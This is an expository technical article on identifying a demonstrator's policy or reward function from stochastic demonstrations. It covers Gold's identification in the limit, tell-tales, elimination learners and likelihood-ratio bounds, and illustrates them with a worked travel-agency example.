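# Identifying a policy or reward function from stochastic demonstrations

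## Policies, rewards and the two sources of randomness

Learning from demonstrations means working out, from a record of an agent's actions, how the agent chooses them or what it is trying to achieve. The agent is called the demonstrator, and whoever studies the record is the learner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function that the controller was minimising, and that economists took up similar questions about preferences in the 1970s. The problem matters today in robotics and self-driving cars because people often find it easier to show a task than to write down a formula for doing it well. Two sources of randomness complicate it, since the demonstrator may choose at random and the world may respond at random.

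*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a small example with both sources of randomness. The demonstrator looks after three fussy clients of an expensive travel agency. At each step, client 1 calls for a restaurant with probability 1/4, clients 2 and 3 each call with probability 1/16, and otherwise nobody calls. When a client calls, the demonstrator sends the agency's restaurant team yes-or-no answers to four questions: whether the restaurant should have lots of vegetarian options, whether it should have a Michelin star, whether it should serve unfamiliar local specialities, and whether it should be Instagrammable. The same client does not always get the same answers, since many clients want variety. For each client and question, the demonstrator answers yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but she could not write these numbers down because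 she goes by intuition. A learner who knows only this has twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are $3^{12}$ = 531,441 possible demonstrators.

### The vocabulary

At each step $t$, the demonstrator takes an action $a_t$ (at the agency, one of the four answers, or nothing if nobody called), and then an observation $o_t$ arrives (who calls next). The history $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ after each history $h$. A stochastic demonstrator draws her action from this distribution, which a deterministic policy concentrates on a single action. The environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action.

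A state is a summary of the history that leaves out nothing relevant to the future. Only the latest caller in the history affects the demonstrator's own choices, but clients quit if their recommendations so far show clearly that she is getting their tastes wrong, so a state of the whole agency has to include that record too. Cohen and colleagues use the entire history as the state, which avoids having to choose what to keep. Most work on rewards instead assumes a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, often finite, and a transition probability $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

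A reward function $f(s,a)$ gives the immediate value of an action in a state. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now. The action value adds the future to the present:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected discounted total of rewards from $s'$ onwards under policy $\pi$.

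The learner's hypothesis class is the set of policies (or reward functions) it considers possible. A prior gives each hypothesis a weight before the learner sees any data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, and its posterior weight is proportional to prior times likelihood. The class may be enormous. Cohen and colleagues give the example of every program that computes a policy, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the truth. Nearly all the guarantees in this field depend on it, though Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic, since no computational model of a person will match the person exactly.

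### Three goals, three standards

The learner's goal might be to identify the demonstrator's policy, which at the agency means the twelve probabilities. It might be to identify the reward function behind the policy, which is the task of inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines this task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Or the goal might only be to do the job as well as the demonstrator does.

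Anyone who has the demonstrator's policy can perform equally well in the same environment by copying it, but a learner can also perform equally well with a different policy. Suppose a client likes two bistros equally and the demonstrator tosses a coin to choose between them. A learner that always books the first one earns just as much but has the wrong policy. A learner can also perform well without identifying the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs almost as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) does not assume that the expert is optimal and requires only that the learner's expected reward fall little short of the expert's.

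Cao and colleagues, following the economist Robert Lucas, argue that the reward itself is worth recovering because people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a rule fitted to the old circumstances misleads in the new ones. If the agency moved its clients to a town whose only starred restaurant is an hour's drive away, the twelve probabilities would be a poor guide to what the demonstrator would recommend there, but her reward function and a description of the town would be a good one.

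Each goal also needs a standard of success. The strictest is identification in the limit, which comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work. It requires the learner to guess after every observation and, from some finite time on, to guess correctly and never change its guess. The learner does not need to know when it has reached that point. With random data, some possible sequences would mislead any learner, so the sensible requirement is identification with probability one, which allows failure on a set of sequences with total probability zero.

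Predictive convergence is a weaker requirement. The learner's probabilities for the next action must approach the demonstrator's along the actual run. Suppose client 3 quits in the first month. The learner may never determine the four numbers for client 3, and so never identify the policy. Its predictions can still become arbitrarily accurate, because it no longer has to predict actions for client 3.

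Neither of these standards specifies how many demonstrations are enough. A finite-sample bound guarantees that after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no larger than some stated amount. Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole demonstrations. For a finite class that contains the expert's policy, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. The agency's half-million candidates are therefore less of a problem than they might seem, since the logarithm of 531,441 is only about twice that of 1,000. The learner still has to tolerate some error and a chance of up to $\delta$ that the bound fails.

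### Why the environment cancels when policies are compared

A history is a sequence of choices and responses, so its probability is a product with one factor for each choice and one for each response:

$$P(h \mid \pi) = \underbrace{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}_{A(h,\pi)} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_t \mu(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)}_{W(h)}.$$

The letters, $A$ for the agent and $W$ for the world, come from Shelton (2013), in *Policy Improvement for POMDPs using Normalized Importance Sampling*, who needed the split for a neighbouring purpose: estimating how well one policy would do from trials run under others. The policy does not occur in $W(h)$. When the learner compares two policies on the same history, the world's factor therefore divides out:

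$$\frac{P(h \mid \pi)}{P(h \mid \pi')} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\pi'(a_t \mid h_{<t})}.$$

Take client 2 and the question about the Michelin star. Suppose the client calls five times and the answers are yes, yes, no, yes, no. If the demonstrator's probability of a yes is 2/3, these answers have probability $(2/3)^3(1/3)^2 = 8/243$. If it is 1/3, they have probability $(1/3)^3(2/3)^2 = 4/243$. For the probability of the whole history one would have to multiply both numbers by the probability that client 2 called at exactly those times and nobody else called at any other, and so on through the record. That factor is minuscule and the learner may have no idea what it is. It is the same in both products, so the likelihood ratio is 2 regardless, and a learner who began with equal weights on 2/3 and 1/3 now holds odds of two to one. (The remaining candidate, a probability of 1, fell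 to zero at the first no.)

This is why the posterior that Cohen and colleagues use contains only policy terms, namely a policy's prior weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the actions the demonstrator took. They assume nothing about the environment and consider this unremarkable, since an imitator does not have to learn how the world works.

The cancellation still holds when states are hidden, as in Shelton's setting. There, $W(h)$ contains the probabilities of unrecorded events, so the learner could not compute it even in principle from what it sees, but $W(h)$ cancels from the ratio. The cancellation also holds if the demonstrator has a private memory. The learner then has to sum over everything the memory might have held, but the whole sum stays inside $A(h,\pi)$.

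This requires that the demonstrator's choices depend only on things the learner also sees, apart from a memory of this kind, and that the learner's prior treat the policy and the environment as independent. If the learner believed that cautious agents tend to work for agencies with impatient clients, the clients' behaviour would be evidence about the agent, and the learner would need a model of it.

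The environment still affects how well the learner does, because it determines which situations come up. Client 1 calls four times as often as client 2, so the learner gets four times as much evidence about client 1.

### Why it does not cancel for rewards

When the hypotheses are reward functions, $W(h)$ still divides out, but $A$ depends on the environment's transition probabilities. A reward function does not by itself assign probabilities to actions. To get them, the learner has to work out what a demonstrator with that reward would do, which requires the action values, and these depend on the transition probabilities.

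A simplified agency makes the point with numbers. There is now one client and, every evening, a choice between a starred restaurant and a plain one. After a plain dinner the client always stays. After a starred dinner the client leaves for good with probability $q$, and the rewards stop. The discount factor is 0.9. The learner sees the demonstrator choose the plain restaurant every evening and assumes that this is optimal for her. Let $f_P$ and $f_S$ be her rewards for a plain and a starred dinner. Plain dinners for ever are worth $f_P/(1-0.9) = 10 f_P$. One starred dinner followed by plain ones is worth $f_S + 0.9(1-q)\cdot 10 f_P$. Her policy is optimal exactly when the first quantity is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

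$$f_S \le (1 + 9q)\, f_P.$$

If starred dinners never drive the client away, the learner can infer that she values them no more than plain ones. If they drive the client away one time in ten, she may value them up to 1.9 times as much and still give them up to keep the client. Her record and policy are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which dinner she prefers without knowing $q$.

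In this example the learner cannot get $q$ from the record either, because she never tries the starred restaurant. A demonstrator who took each option now and then would be more informative. Cao and colleagues point out that if every combination of state and action keeps recurring, counting is enough, because the observed frequencies of actions converge to the policy and the observed frequencies of next states converge to the transition probabilities. So the randomness that makes a demonstrator's policy harder to estimate also shows the learner what happens after actions that a deterministic demonstrator would have avoided. Cao and colleagues treat inferring a reward from a known policy as a separate problem, and they show that many rewards can remain possible even when the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

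### Where the demonstrator's randomness comes from

Suppose the record shows that a client got a starred restaurant on one evening in three, with no visible pattern. The demonstrator may be randomizing deliberately because the client likes variety. She may know that plain restaurants suit this client but, in her haste, tick the wrong box by mistake a third of the time. Or she may be following a deterministic rule. Perhaps the client mentions on the telephone whether there is something to celebrate, and she always asks for a starred restaurant when there is, which happens on one evening in three. Her choices then appear random because the record leaves out the telephone call.

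Work on learning rewards has had to allow for the last two possibilities. Abbeel and Ng assume the expert is trying to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses an objection to early methods that looked for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a fixed margin. The objection is that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the features used to build the learner's reward miss things the expert cared about.

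The explanation hardly matters for predicting the demonstrator as long as the agency doesn't change. If celebrations fall independently from one evening to the next, all three explanations give the same policy over the visible record, which is to choose the starred restaurant with probability 1/3, so further observation cannot distinguish them. The explanation matters a great deal for inferring the reward, because whenever she chooses the starred restaurant, it is the worse choice if she is making a mistake and the better one if she is acting on the telephone call. Deliberate mixing is puzzling because a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A demonstrator who simply maximised expected reward could provide variety by working through a rota instead of drawing lots. To learn a reward from random choices, the learner therefore has to assume some rule that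 turns values into probabilities, such as the softmax rule, under which the odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with its value.

Missing information can also undo the cancellation for policies. Suppose celebrations last a week and the client dines out more often during them. A cluster of calls then makes a star more likely, by an amount that depends on how strongly calls are associated with celebrations. A learner who cannot hear the telephone needs to know this fact about the environment to infer the demonstrator's action probabilities from the visible record.

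## Gold's identification in the limit and learning by elimination

In his 1967 paper, Gold wanted a precise model of what it takes to learn to speak a language, partly because he was interested in how children do it. He noted that people cannot fully state the rules of a language they speak. A learner therefore has to work from examples, as the learner at the travel agency does. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the forty years of research that grew out of the model.

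In this model, a language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner knows a class of languages that includes the target. It receives an endless sequence of examples, and its guesses are descriptions of languages, such as grammars or programs that decide which strings belong. Gold considered two kinds of sequence. A text contains every string of the target at least once and nothing else, in any order and with any repetitions. An informant contains every string over the alphabet, each labeled as inside or outside the target. The learner identifies a language if it meets Gold's standard on every text (or every informant) for that language. It identifies the class if it identifies every language in the class.

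Only a class of languages can be hard to learn in this sense, because a learner can identify any single language by always guessing it. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, found several authors who had missed this and attributed unlearnability to the complexity of particular languages. The difficulty depends on how the languages in the class relate to one another. An infinite class in which no two languages share a string is easy to learn, however complex its languages are, because the first example identifies the language.

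### Why positive examples are not enough

The class of all finite languages is learnable from text. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far, and once every string of the target has appeared in the text, that guess is correct and never changes. But if the class also contains even one infinite language, no learner can identify every language in the class from text.

To see why, suppose that some learner identified every finite language and the infinite language $L_\infty$, whose strings are $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$. We first show it $s_1$ repeatedly. Repeating $s_1$ forever would give a text for $\{s_1\}$, so the learner must eventually guess $\{s_1\}$. When it does, we switch to repeating $s_2$. Repeating $s_2$ forever would make the whole sequence a text for $\{s_1, s_2\}$, so the learner must eventually guess $\{s_1, s_2\}$. We then switch to $s_3$, and so on. The resulting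 sequence contains every string of $L_\infty$ and no others, so it is a text for $L_\infty$. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this text, so it does not identify $L_\infty$, contradicting our assumption.

The proof puts no limit on the learner's memory or computing power. Johnson stresses that it also covers learners with built-in biases. A preference for small languages, or for general ones, changes which texts the learner fails on, but there is always at least one. He also gives a more general form of the result, which requires only that the class contain an infinite chain of languages, each strictly inside the next, and their union. Many familiar classes are therefore impossible to identify from text. For example, the regular languages, which are those a finite automaton can recognise, include all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify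 the class.

An informant removes this difficulty. If the learner guesses $L_\infty$ and the target is finite, the informant eventually labels some string of $L_\infty$ as outside the target. A text contains only strings in the target, so it eventually contradicts a guess that leaves some of them out, but never a guess that includes all of them plus extra strings.

### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when a learner can avoid getting stuck on a guess that is too large. A tell-tale for a language $L$ is a finite set $T$ of strings from $L$ such that no language in the class contains all of $T$ and lies strictly inside $L$. Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can safely guess $L$. If the target is a different language, it contains a string outside $L$, and that string will appear in the text.

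Suppose the agency's demonstrator books one of its clients into plain restaurants (P), starred restaurants (S) and hotel dining rooms (H), and the learner wants to know which kinds she ever uses for him. It considers three sets in this order: {P, S, H}, {P, S} and {P}. If it guesses the first set that contains every kind seen so far, it will always guess {P, S, H}, even if she only books him into plain restaurants. Suitable tell-tales for the three sets are {H}, {S} and {P}. A learner that uses them guesses the first set that contains every kind seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared. On the record P, P, S, P, it guesses {P}, {P}, {P, S}, {P, S}, and it moves to the largest set only if she books a hotel dining room.

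The rule also works for infinite lists. Suppose the target is $L$ and the learner's guesses settle on $L_j$, with tell-tale $T_j$. Everything in the text lies in $L_j$, so $L \subseteq L_j$. All of $T_j$ has appeared, so $T_j \subseteq L$. By the definition of a tell-tale, $L = L_j$. The guesses settle because the target qualifies permanently once its finite tell-tale has appeared, and from some point on, each of the finitely many languages before it in the list either always qualifies or never does.

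Angluin also proved that every class learnable from text has tell-tales. If a learner identifies $L$, there is a finite sequence of strings from $L$ after which no further strings from $L$ change its guess. Otherwise, one could build a text for $L$ that made the learner change its guess infinitely often. The strings in that sequence form a tell-tale. If a smaller language in the class contained them all and lay inside $L$, a text for it could begin with the same sequence, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing $L$.

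A class can be unlearnable even when every language in it is infinite. The class of all sets that leave out exactly one of the strings a, aa, aaa and so on is learnable, because none of these sets contains another, so any single string in a set is a tell-tale for it. Adding the set of all the strings makes the class unlearnable. Any finite subset $T$ of the full set misses some string, and the set that omits only that string contains $T$ but is strictly smaller than the full set, so the full set has no tell-tale.

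A learner that is a computer program also needs some way to obtain the tell-tales. Angluin showed that it is enough to have a program that lists the members of each tell-tale, even if it never indicates that a list is complete. The learner may then guess too large a language for a while, and drop that guess when the program lists a further member that the text has not yet shown. Lange and colleagues report that Lange and Zeugmann later found a learnable class for which no learner can avoid guessing too large a language.

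### The actions a random demonstrator might take

The support of a stochastic policy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Finding the support is Gold's text problem, where the support corresponds to the language and the demonstrator's record corresponds to the text, because the record shows only which actions she took and never which actions she would not take. If she always answers yes but the learner supposes that she sometimes answers no, no entry in the record will contradict that hypothesis.

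With finitely many actions and a fixed support, the remedy is to guess that the support is the set of actions seen so far. The problem is more serious with infinitely many actions. Suppose the demonstrator names restaurants from an infinite supply, and the learner knows she will recommend any of them to a certain client, except perhaps one that he hates. This has the same structure as the enlarged class in the last example. A learner that looks only at which names have come up cannot always determine whether there is a hated restaurant. Learning is harder still if the support can change with the whole history, because a single run passes through each history at most once and shows one action there, so the record is not even a text in Gold's sense.

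Gold's theorem does not settle whether a policy or reward function can be identified from stochastic demonstrations, because its proof uses an order of examples chosen to mislead the learner. A demonstrator who draws her actions at random does not choose their order to mislead, and the frequencies of her actions carry information that Gold's model does not use.

Some imitators do not need to know the support. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, describe a result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan on a task that uses the same kind of text but asks the learner to respond to each example with a string that belongs to the target and has not yet appeared. For every countable class of infinite languages, some learner succeeds at every step from some point on, even where identification is impossible. In the example of the client who hates at most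 one restaurant, suppose the restaurants are numbered and the learner always suggests the one just after the highest number seen so far. Since the demonstrator recommends infinitely many restaurants, the suggestions eventually pass the hated one, if it exists, and are all acceptable from then on, although the learner never finds out whether the client hates any restaurant.

### Deterministic demonstrators and learning by elimination

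When a demonstrator with a deterministic policy answers yes after some history, she also shows that she does not answer no after it. Her record therefore resembles an informant more than a text, and Gold's simple method of identification by enumeration applies. The learner lists the policies in the class as $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ and always guesses the first one that fits the whole record. This is an elimination learner, since a policy that has failed to fit once will never fit again.

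Suppose the true policy is $\pi_k$, and the learner predicts each action to be the one its current guess would take. Since $\pi_k$ is consistent with every observed action, the guess never moves past position $k$. Each wrong prediction permanently eliminates the current guess, and only $k-1$ policies come before $\pi_k$, so the learner makes at most $k-1$ wrong predictions. The guess changes only after a wrong prediction, so it eventually stops changing.

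When the class is finite, with $N$ policies, the learner can do better by predicting whichever next action is most common among the policies that still fit the record. If the prediction is wrong, at most half of those policies chose the demonstrator's actual action, because it was no more common than the predicted one. Only the policies that chose it remain, so each mistake at least halves the number remaining. The true policy is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. For a million policies, that is at most 19 mistakes instead of a possible 999,999.

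A similar vote works for an infinite class if each policy's vote counts in proportion to its prior weight. If the weights sum to at most 1 and the true policy has weight $w$, the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes.

A small example lets us compare the two learners. The agency sends a new client to plain restaurants for his first few dinners and to starred ones after that. Policy $j$ starts the starred dinners at dinner $j$, where $j$ runs from 1 to 8. Each learner knows this custom but not the true value of $j$, which is 6.

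| Dinner | Policies that still fit | First policy in the list predicts | The vote predicts | She books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | starred | plain (7 to 1) | plain |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | starred | plain (6 to 1) | plain |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | starred | plain (5 to 1) | plain |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | starred | plain (4 to 1) | plain |
| 5 | 5 to 8 | starred | plain (3 to 1) | plain |
| 6 | 6 to 8 | starred | plain (2 to 1) | starred |
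| 7 | 6 | starred | starred (1 to 0) | starred |

The list learner is wrong at each of the first five dinners, which makes exactly $k-1$ mistakes. The voting learner is wrong once, at dinner 6, and that mistake eliminates two policies. Its bound was $\log_2 8 = 3$ mistakes. It can reach that bound on some classes of eight policies, such as the eight ways of assigning starred or plain restaurants to three clients. There, each client's first dinner splits the surviving policies evenly, and the learner may break every tie the wrong way.

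The number of mistakes depends heavily on the order of the list. If policy 8 had been first and policy 1 last, the list learner would have predicted plain restaurants for the first six dinners and made only one mistake. A sensible learner puts the policies it finds most plausible near the front.

These results still hold if the client calls at random. If he calls with probability 1/4 at each step, the sixth dinner comes at step 24 on average and sometimes much later, but the list learner always makes its five mistakes before then. Both proofs depend only on the number of contradictions, not on how likely any observation was, so the bounds hold for every sequence of observations the environment could produce. In the earlier factorisation, the agent's factor $A(h,\pi)$ is 1 for a deterministic policy that fits the record and 0 for one that does not, so elimination agrees with updating by Bayes'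 rule. If the demonstrator randomises, the factor can lie strictly between 0 and 1, and elimination no longer agrees with Bayes' rule.

### Agreement on the observed run

A client who quits can still keep the learner from finding the true policy, as client 3 did earlier. If this client leaves after his third dinner, policies 4 to 8 will always fit the record, and the list learner will stay with policy 4 even though the true policy is policy 6. In general, elimination finds a policy that agrees with the demonstrator on the observed run but may differ on histories outside it, which Gold's informant would have covered.

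The demonstrator's own choices also limit what a learner can find out. If she never starts a client on starred restaurants, the record contains no examples of how she would continue after such a start. A learner that reproduces her choices from the first dinner onwards will not need to know this, but one that takes over a client from a different agent might.

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, build this restriction into their definition of success. They study learners that observe a computation and try to identify the function it computes. The examples may come from only some of the possible inputs, and the learner has to find a function that is correct on those inputs.

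### Lists that no program can produce

The list learner also has to work out what each listed policy would do. If the list contains arbitrary programs, this is impossible in general, because some programs run forever on some histories and the learner cannot always tell them from slow ones. A program also cannot list all the policies that always produce an answer and no others. Given any such list, a policy that at step $t$ does something different from what the $t$-th listed policy would do always produces an answer but is not on the list.

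Gold proved that no learner, however clever, can manage without a list. No program can identify all total recursive functions from inputs and outputs alone. A function is total recursive if some program computes it and gives an answer for every input. For any given learner, the proof constructs a function on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

No program can identify every computable policy in the limit, even when the demonstrator has only two actions, 0 and 1, and the environment does nothing. The proof adapts Gold's argument. Suppose some program could identify them all. After any record, the demonstrator might continue with 0 forever, or with a single 1 and then 0 forever. These are different policies, so the learner must eventually guess differently on the two continuations, and at least one of those guesses must differ from its current one. The demonstrator can therefore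 find a continuation on which the learner's guess changes, follow it until the change happens, and repeat. She does this by running the learner's program, so her policy is computable, but the learner never settles on a guess.

A learner that is not a program avoids this problem, because the demonstrator could not simulate it. The computable policies form a countable list, although no program can produce it. A learner that had the list could guess the first policy on it that fits the demonstrations.

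### Watching the computation

Gold's result concerns learners that see only inputs and outputs. Papazov and Flammarion argue that real-world learners usually see more. For example, a student can watch a teacher work through a problem. They add two kinds of observation to Gold's model.

In a time-bound observation, the learner sees an input, an output, and a rough upper limit on the number of steps the computation took. The limit only has to be correct up to a constant factor, which the learner need not know. A robot could get such a limit by timing how long a terminal takes to reply.

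A policy-trajectory observation shows everything the computing agent visibly does. For a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer as a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, it includes the symbol read, the symbol written and the movement along the tape at every step. It does not include the machine's internal state.

Their first positive theorem shows that inputs and outputs alone are enough if the learner knows that the target belongs to a class with a suitable time limit, such as the functions computable in polynomial time. The learner runs the first $C$ Turing machines in a list on all the inputs seen so far, giving each a step limit that grows with $C$ and with the length of the input. It guesses the first machine that gets every answer right within the limit. If none does, it raises $C$ and tries again. The step limit keeps the learner from waiting forever on a machine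 that never halts.

With time-bound observations, the same method identifies every function that a program can compute, including functions that are undefined on some inputs (the learner sees only inputs that lead to an answer). This result is proved for the case where the observed computer is a Turing machine. Extending it to any physical device requires the unproved assumption that a Turing machine can simulate any such device without too much slowdown.

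When the data are policy trajectories, the problem reduces to learning finite-state transducers, which are machines with finitely many internal states that produce an output symbol for each input symbol. A Turing machine's control unit is a transducer whose input is the symbol it reads and whose output is the symbol it writes together with its next movement. Transducers always produce an output, and a program can list them all, so guessing the first one that fits the data works again.

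A characteristic set for a machine is a set of inputs that is enough for the learner to find the right function, whatever further examples it sees. In their negative theorem, Papazov and Flammarion prove that no learner has characteristic sets whose total amount of data stays below a computable bound, even when the learner sees full trajectories and the machines run in linear time.

The proof takes any program and any input, and builds two machines. Given a string of length $n$, each machine runs the program on the chosen input for $n$ steps. If the program has halted by then, one machine writes 1 and the other writes 0. Otherwise, both machines behave identically and stop. If the program halts only after a million steps, no string shorter than a million symbols distinguishes the machines, and if it never halts, no string does. If we could compute a bound on the data needed to tell such machines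 apart, we would know how long to wait before concluding that the program never halts. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Turing machines are therefore not learnable from polynomial amounts of data under any of the three kinds of observation. Papazov and Flammarion suggest that this measure of data may be unfair to the learner, because the difficulty in the proof comes from the length of the examples, and a single long example might be enough. They leave open whether an efficient learner could learn from few examples. Their own method, which works through a list, takes more than exponential time in the size of the target machine.

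They compare their trajectories with the demonstrations used to train robots, and call the similarities superficial. The expert demonstrating to a robot may act at random, while their agent always takes the same action after the same history. The agent's environment changes only when the agent acts on it, and they leave reactive environments for future research. The list learner's bound would still hold in a reactive environment, but it requires a deterministic agent, because only then does one mismatch rule out a hypothesis.

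## Why elimination fails when the demonstrator is random

A learner that watches a deterministic demonstrator can safely and permanently discard a policy after one wrong prediction. Cohen and colleagues remark, without proof, that randomness makes "single-elimination-style learning" impossible, citing Gold's 1967 paper for that style of learning. Their remark is about countable classes whose policies may randomise in any way, and it is correct for classes that broad. Elimination still works for some narrower classes. When it fails, it does so in one of two opposite ways, depending on whether the hypotheses allow for the randomness.

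### Too much elimination or too little

Suppose a client wants a starred restaurant exactly when he dines with colleagues. The demonstrator knows this rule and makes his bookings, but each time she independently chooses the wrong kind of restaurant with probability 0.01. The learner sees each booking and whether the client dined with colleagues. It considers only deterministic policies, including the client's rule, and eliminates any policy that disagrees with a booking. The client's rule survives $n$ bookings with probability $0.99^n$, which is 0.37 for 100 bookings and 0.00004 for 1,000.

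The other policies are eliminated too, because the demonstrator always has at least a 1% chance of doing something other than what a given deterministic policy predicts. With probability one, its actions eventually contradict every policy in the class. If the class is finite, the learner runs out of policies to guess, and if it is infinite, the learner never settles on a guess. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe the same problem for a learner that looks for a rule consistent with a set of labelled examples, where a single wrong label may leave no rule in the class that fits.

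The learner could build the slips into its hypotheses, so that each policy follows some rule with probability 0.99 and does the opposite otherwise. The class then contains the demonstrator's true policy, but no record can contradict any policy in the class. An elimination learner will therefore guess the first policy on its list forever, even if that policy's rule has been wrong for half of the demonstrator's bookings.

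A learner can still safely eliminate a hypothesis when the demonstrator takes an action to which it gives probability zero, because the demonstrator never takes an action to which her own policy gives probability zero. At the agency, the learner can drop "always yes" at her first no. Cohen and colleagues report the posterior weights from one run of their simulated agency after 1,000 steps. "Always yes" has weight zero for nine of the twelve questions, and she had answered yes every time to the other three. But elimination alone would never decide between the candidates 1/3 and 2/3 on those nine questions.

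Elimination is enough for some policy classes. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator follows one of two policies. Each evening she tosses a coin, either between plain and starred restaurants or between starred restaurants and hotel dining rooms. The first time the demonstrator books a plain restaurant or a hotel dining room, the learner can rule out one of the policies. Elimination fails when policies allow the same actions and differ only in the probabilities of those actions.

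### Discarding a policy that falls behind

A natural fix is to discard a policy once the demonstrations have made it much less likely than a rival. Suppose the demonstrator answers a question yes with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the true probability is 2/3. Each yes doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of 2/3 and each no halves it, so the base-2 logarithm of the ratio rises by one with each yes and falls by one with each no. We call this logarithm the true policy's lead, in bits. It rises by an average of $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$ per answer.

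The lead is unreliable at first. After $n$ answers it averages $n/3$ bits, with a standard deviation of about $0.94\sqrt{n}$, which exceeds the average until $n$ is about 8. In the run that Cohen and colleagues print, the record held 18 answers about whether client 3 wanted vegetarian options, ten no and eight yes, which gives odds of only four to one in favour of 1/3.

Now let the learner discard whichever policy first trails by $m$ bits. To find the chance that it discards the truth, take any sequence of answers that ends with the true policy $m$ bits behind, and swap every yes with every no. The swapped sequence ends with the true policy $m$ bits ahead. It contains $m$ more yeses than noes, where the original contained $m$ more noes than yeses, so it is $2^m$ times as probable. Every losing sequence has exactly one such partner, so the truth is $2^m$ times as likely to win as to lose,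 and it loses with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+2^m}.$$

The average lead when the contest ends is $m(2^m-1)/(2^m+1)$ bits. Each answer adds an average of 1/3 of a bit to the lead, so the contest takes $3m(2^m-1)/(2^m+1)$ answers on average.

| Lead required | Chance of discarding the truth | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1/9 | 7 |
| 5 bits | 1/33 | 14 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,025 | 30 |
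| 20 bits | 1/1,048,577 | 60 |

With a threshold of one bit, the learner decides after a single answer and is wrong one time in three. Each extra bit roughly halves the risk of error and requires about three more answers.

### A bound for any two policies

The calculation above used the symmetry between 1/3 and 2/3, but a similar bound holds for any two policies. Let $\pi$ be the true policy, $\pi'$ a false one, and $L$ the likelihood ratio $P(h \mid \pi')/P(h \mid \pi)$, which starts at 1. When the demonstrator takes action $a$, the ratio is multiplied by $\pi'(a \mid h)/\pi(a \mid h)$. She chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, so the expected value of this factor is

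$$\sum_{a:\,\pi(a \mid h)>0} \pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\pi'(a \mid h)}{\pi(a \mid h)} \;=\; \sum_{a:\,\pi(a \mid h)>0} \pi'(a \mid h) \;\le\; 1.$$

The expected ratio therefore never increases. Suppose the learner watches until $L$ reaches some number $c > 1$, or until step $n$ if that comes sooner. The expected value of $L$ when it stops is still at most 1. Since $L$ is never negative and is at least $c$ whenever it has reached $c$, the probability of reaching $c$ by step $n$ is at most $1/c$. This holds for every $n$, so

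$$P(L \text{ ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that a given false policy ever becomes 1,000 times as likely as the true one is at most 1/1,000, however long the record. The environment's factor has cancelled from $L$, so the bound holds however the clients respond to their recommendations.

In the example of 1/3 and 2/3, the bound is exact because the probability that the truth ever trails by 10 bits is 1/1,024. The table's figure of 1/1,025 is slightly smaller because the learner sometimes declares the truth the winner before a run of misleading observations that would have put it 10 bits behind.

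### Why no threshold is safe

A higher threshold makes a mistake less likely but never impossible. With a threshold of 10 bits, ten noes in a row at the start are enough to discard the hypothesis 2/3. If that hypothesis is true, this happens with probability $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049.

No rule for permanently removing policies solves the problem, even one with a threshold that rises over time. Suppose the learner permanently discards 1/3 after some finite record of yeses and noes. Any such record has positive probability when 1/3 is true, so the learner has a positive chance of discarding the right answer. A learner that never discards either policy isn't an elimination learner. So no elimination learner can identify both policies with probability one, and Cohen and colleagues' remark is exact in this sense.

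A learner that simply guesses whichever policy is ahead does better, because it can change its mind. If 2/3 is true, the proportion of yeses tends to 2/3, so with probability one the true policy eventually takes the lead and keeps it. Over an endless record, the false policy is strictly ahead after only three answers on average. (The truth ever falls $k$ bits behind with probability $2^{-k}$, and if it does, its lead is at that value three times on average. Adding $3 \times 2^{-k}$ over all $k \ge 1$ gives 3.)

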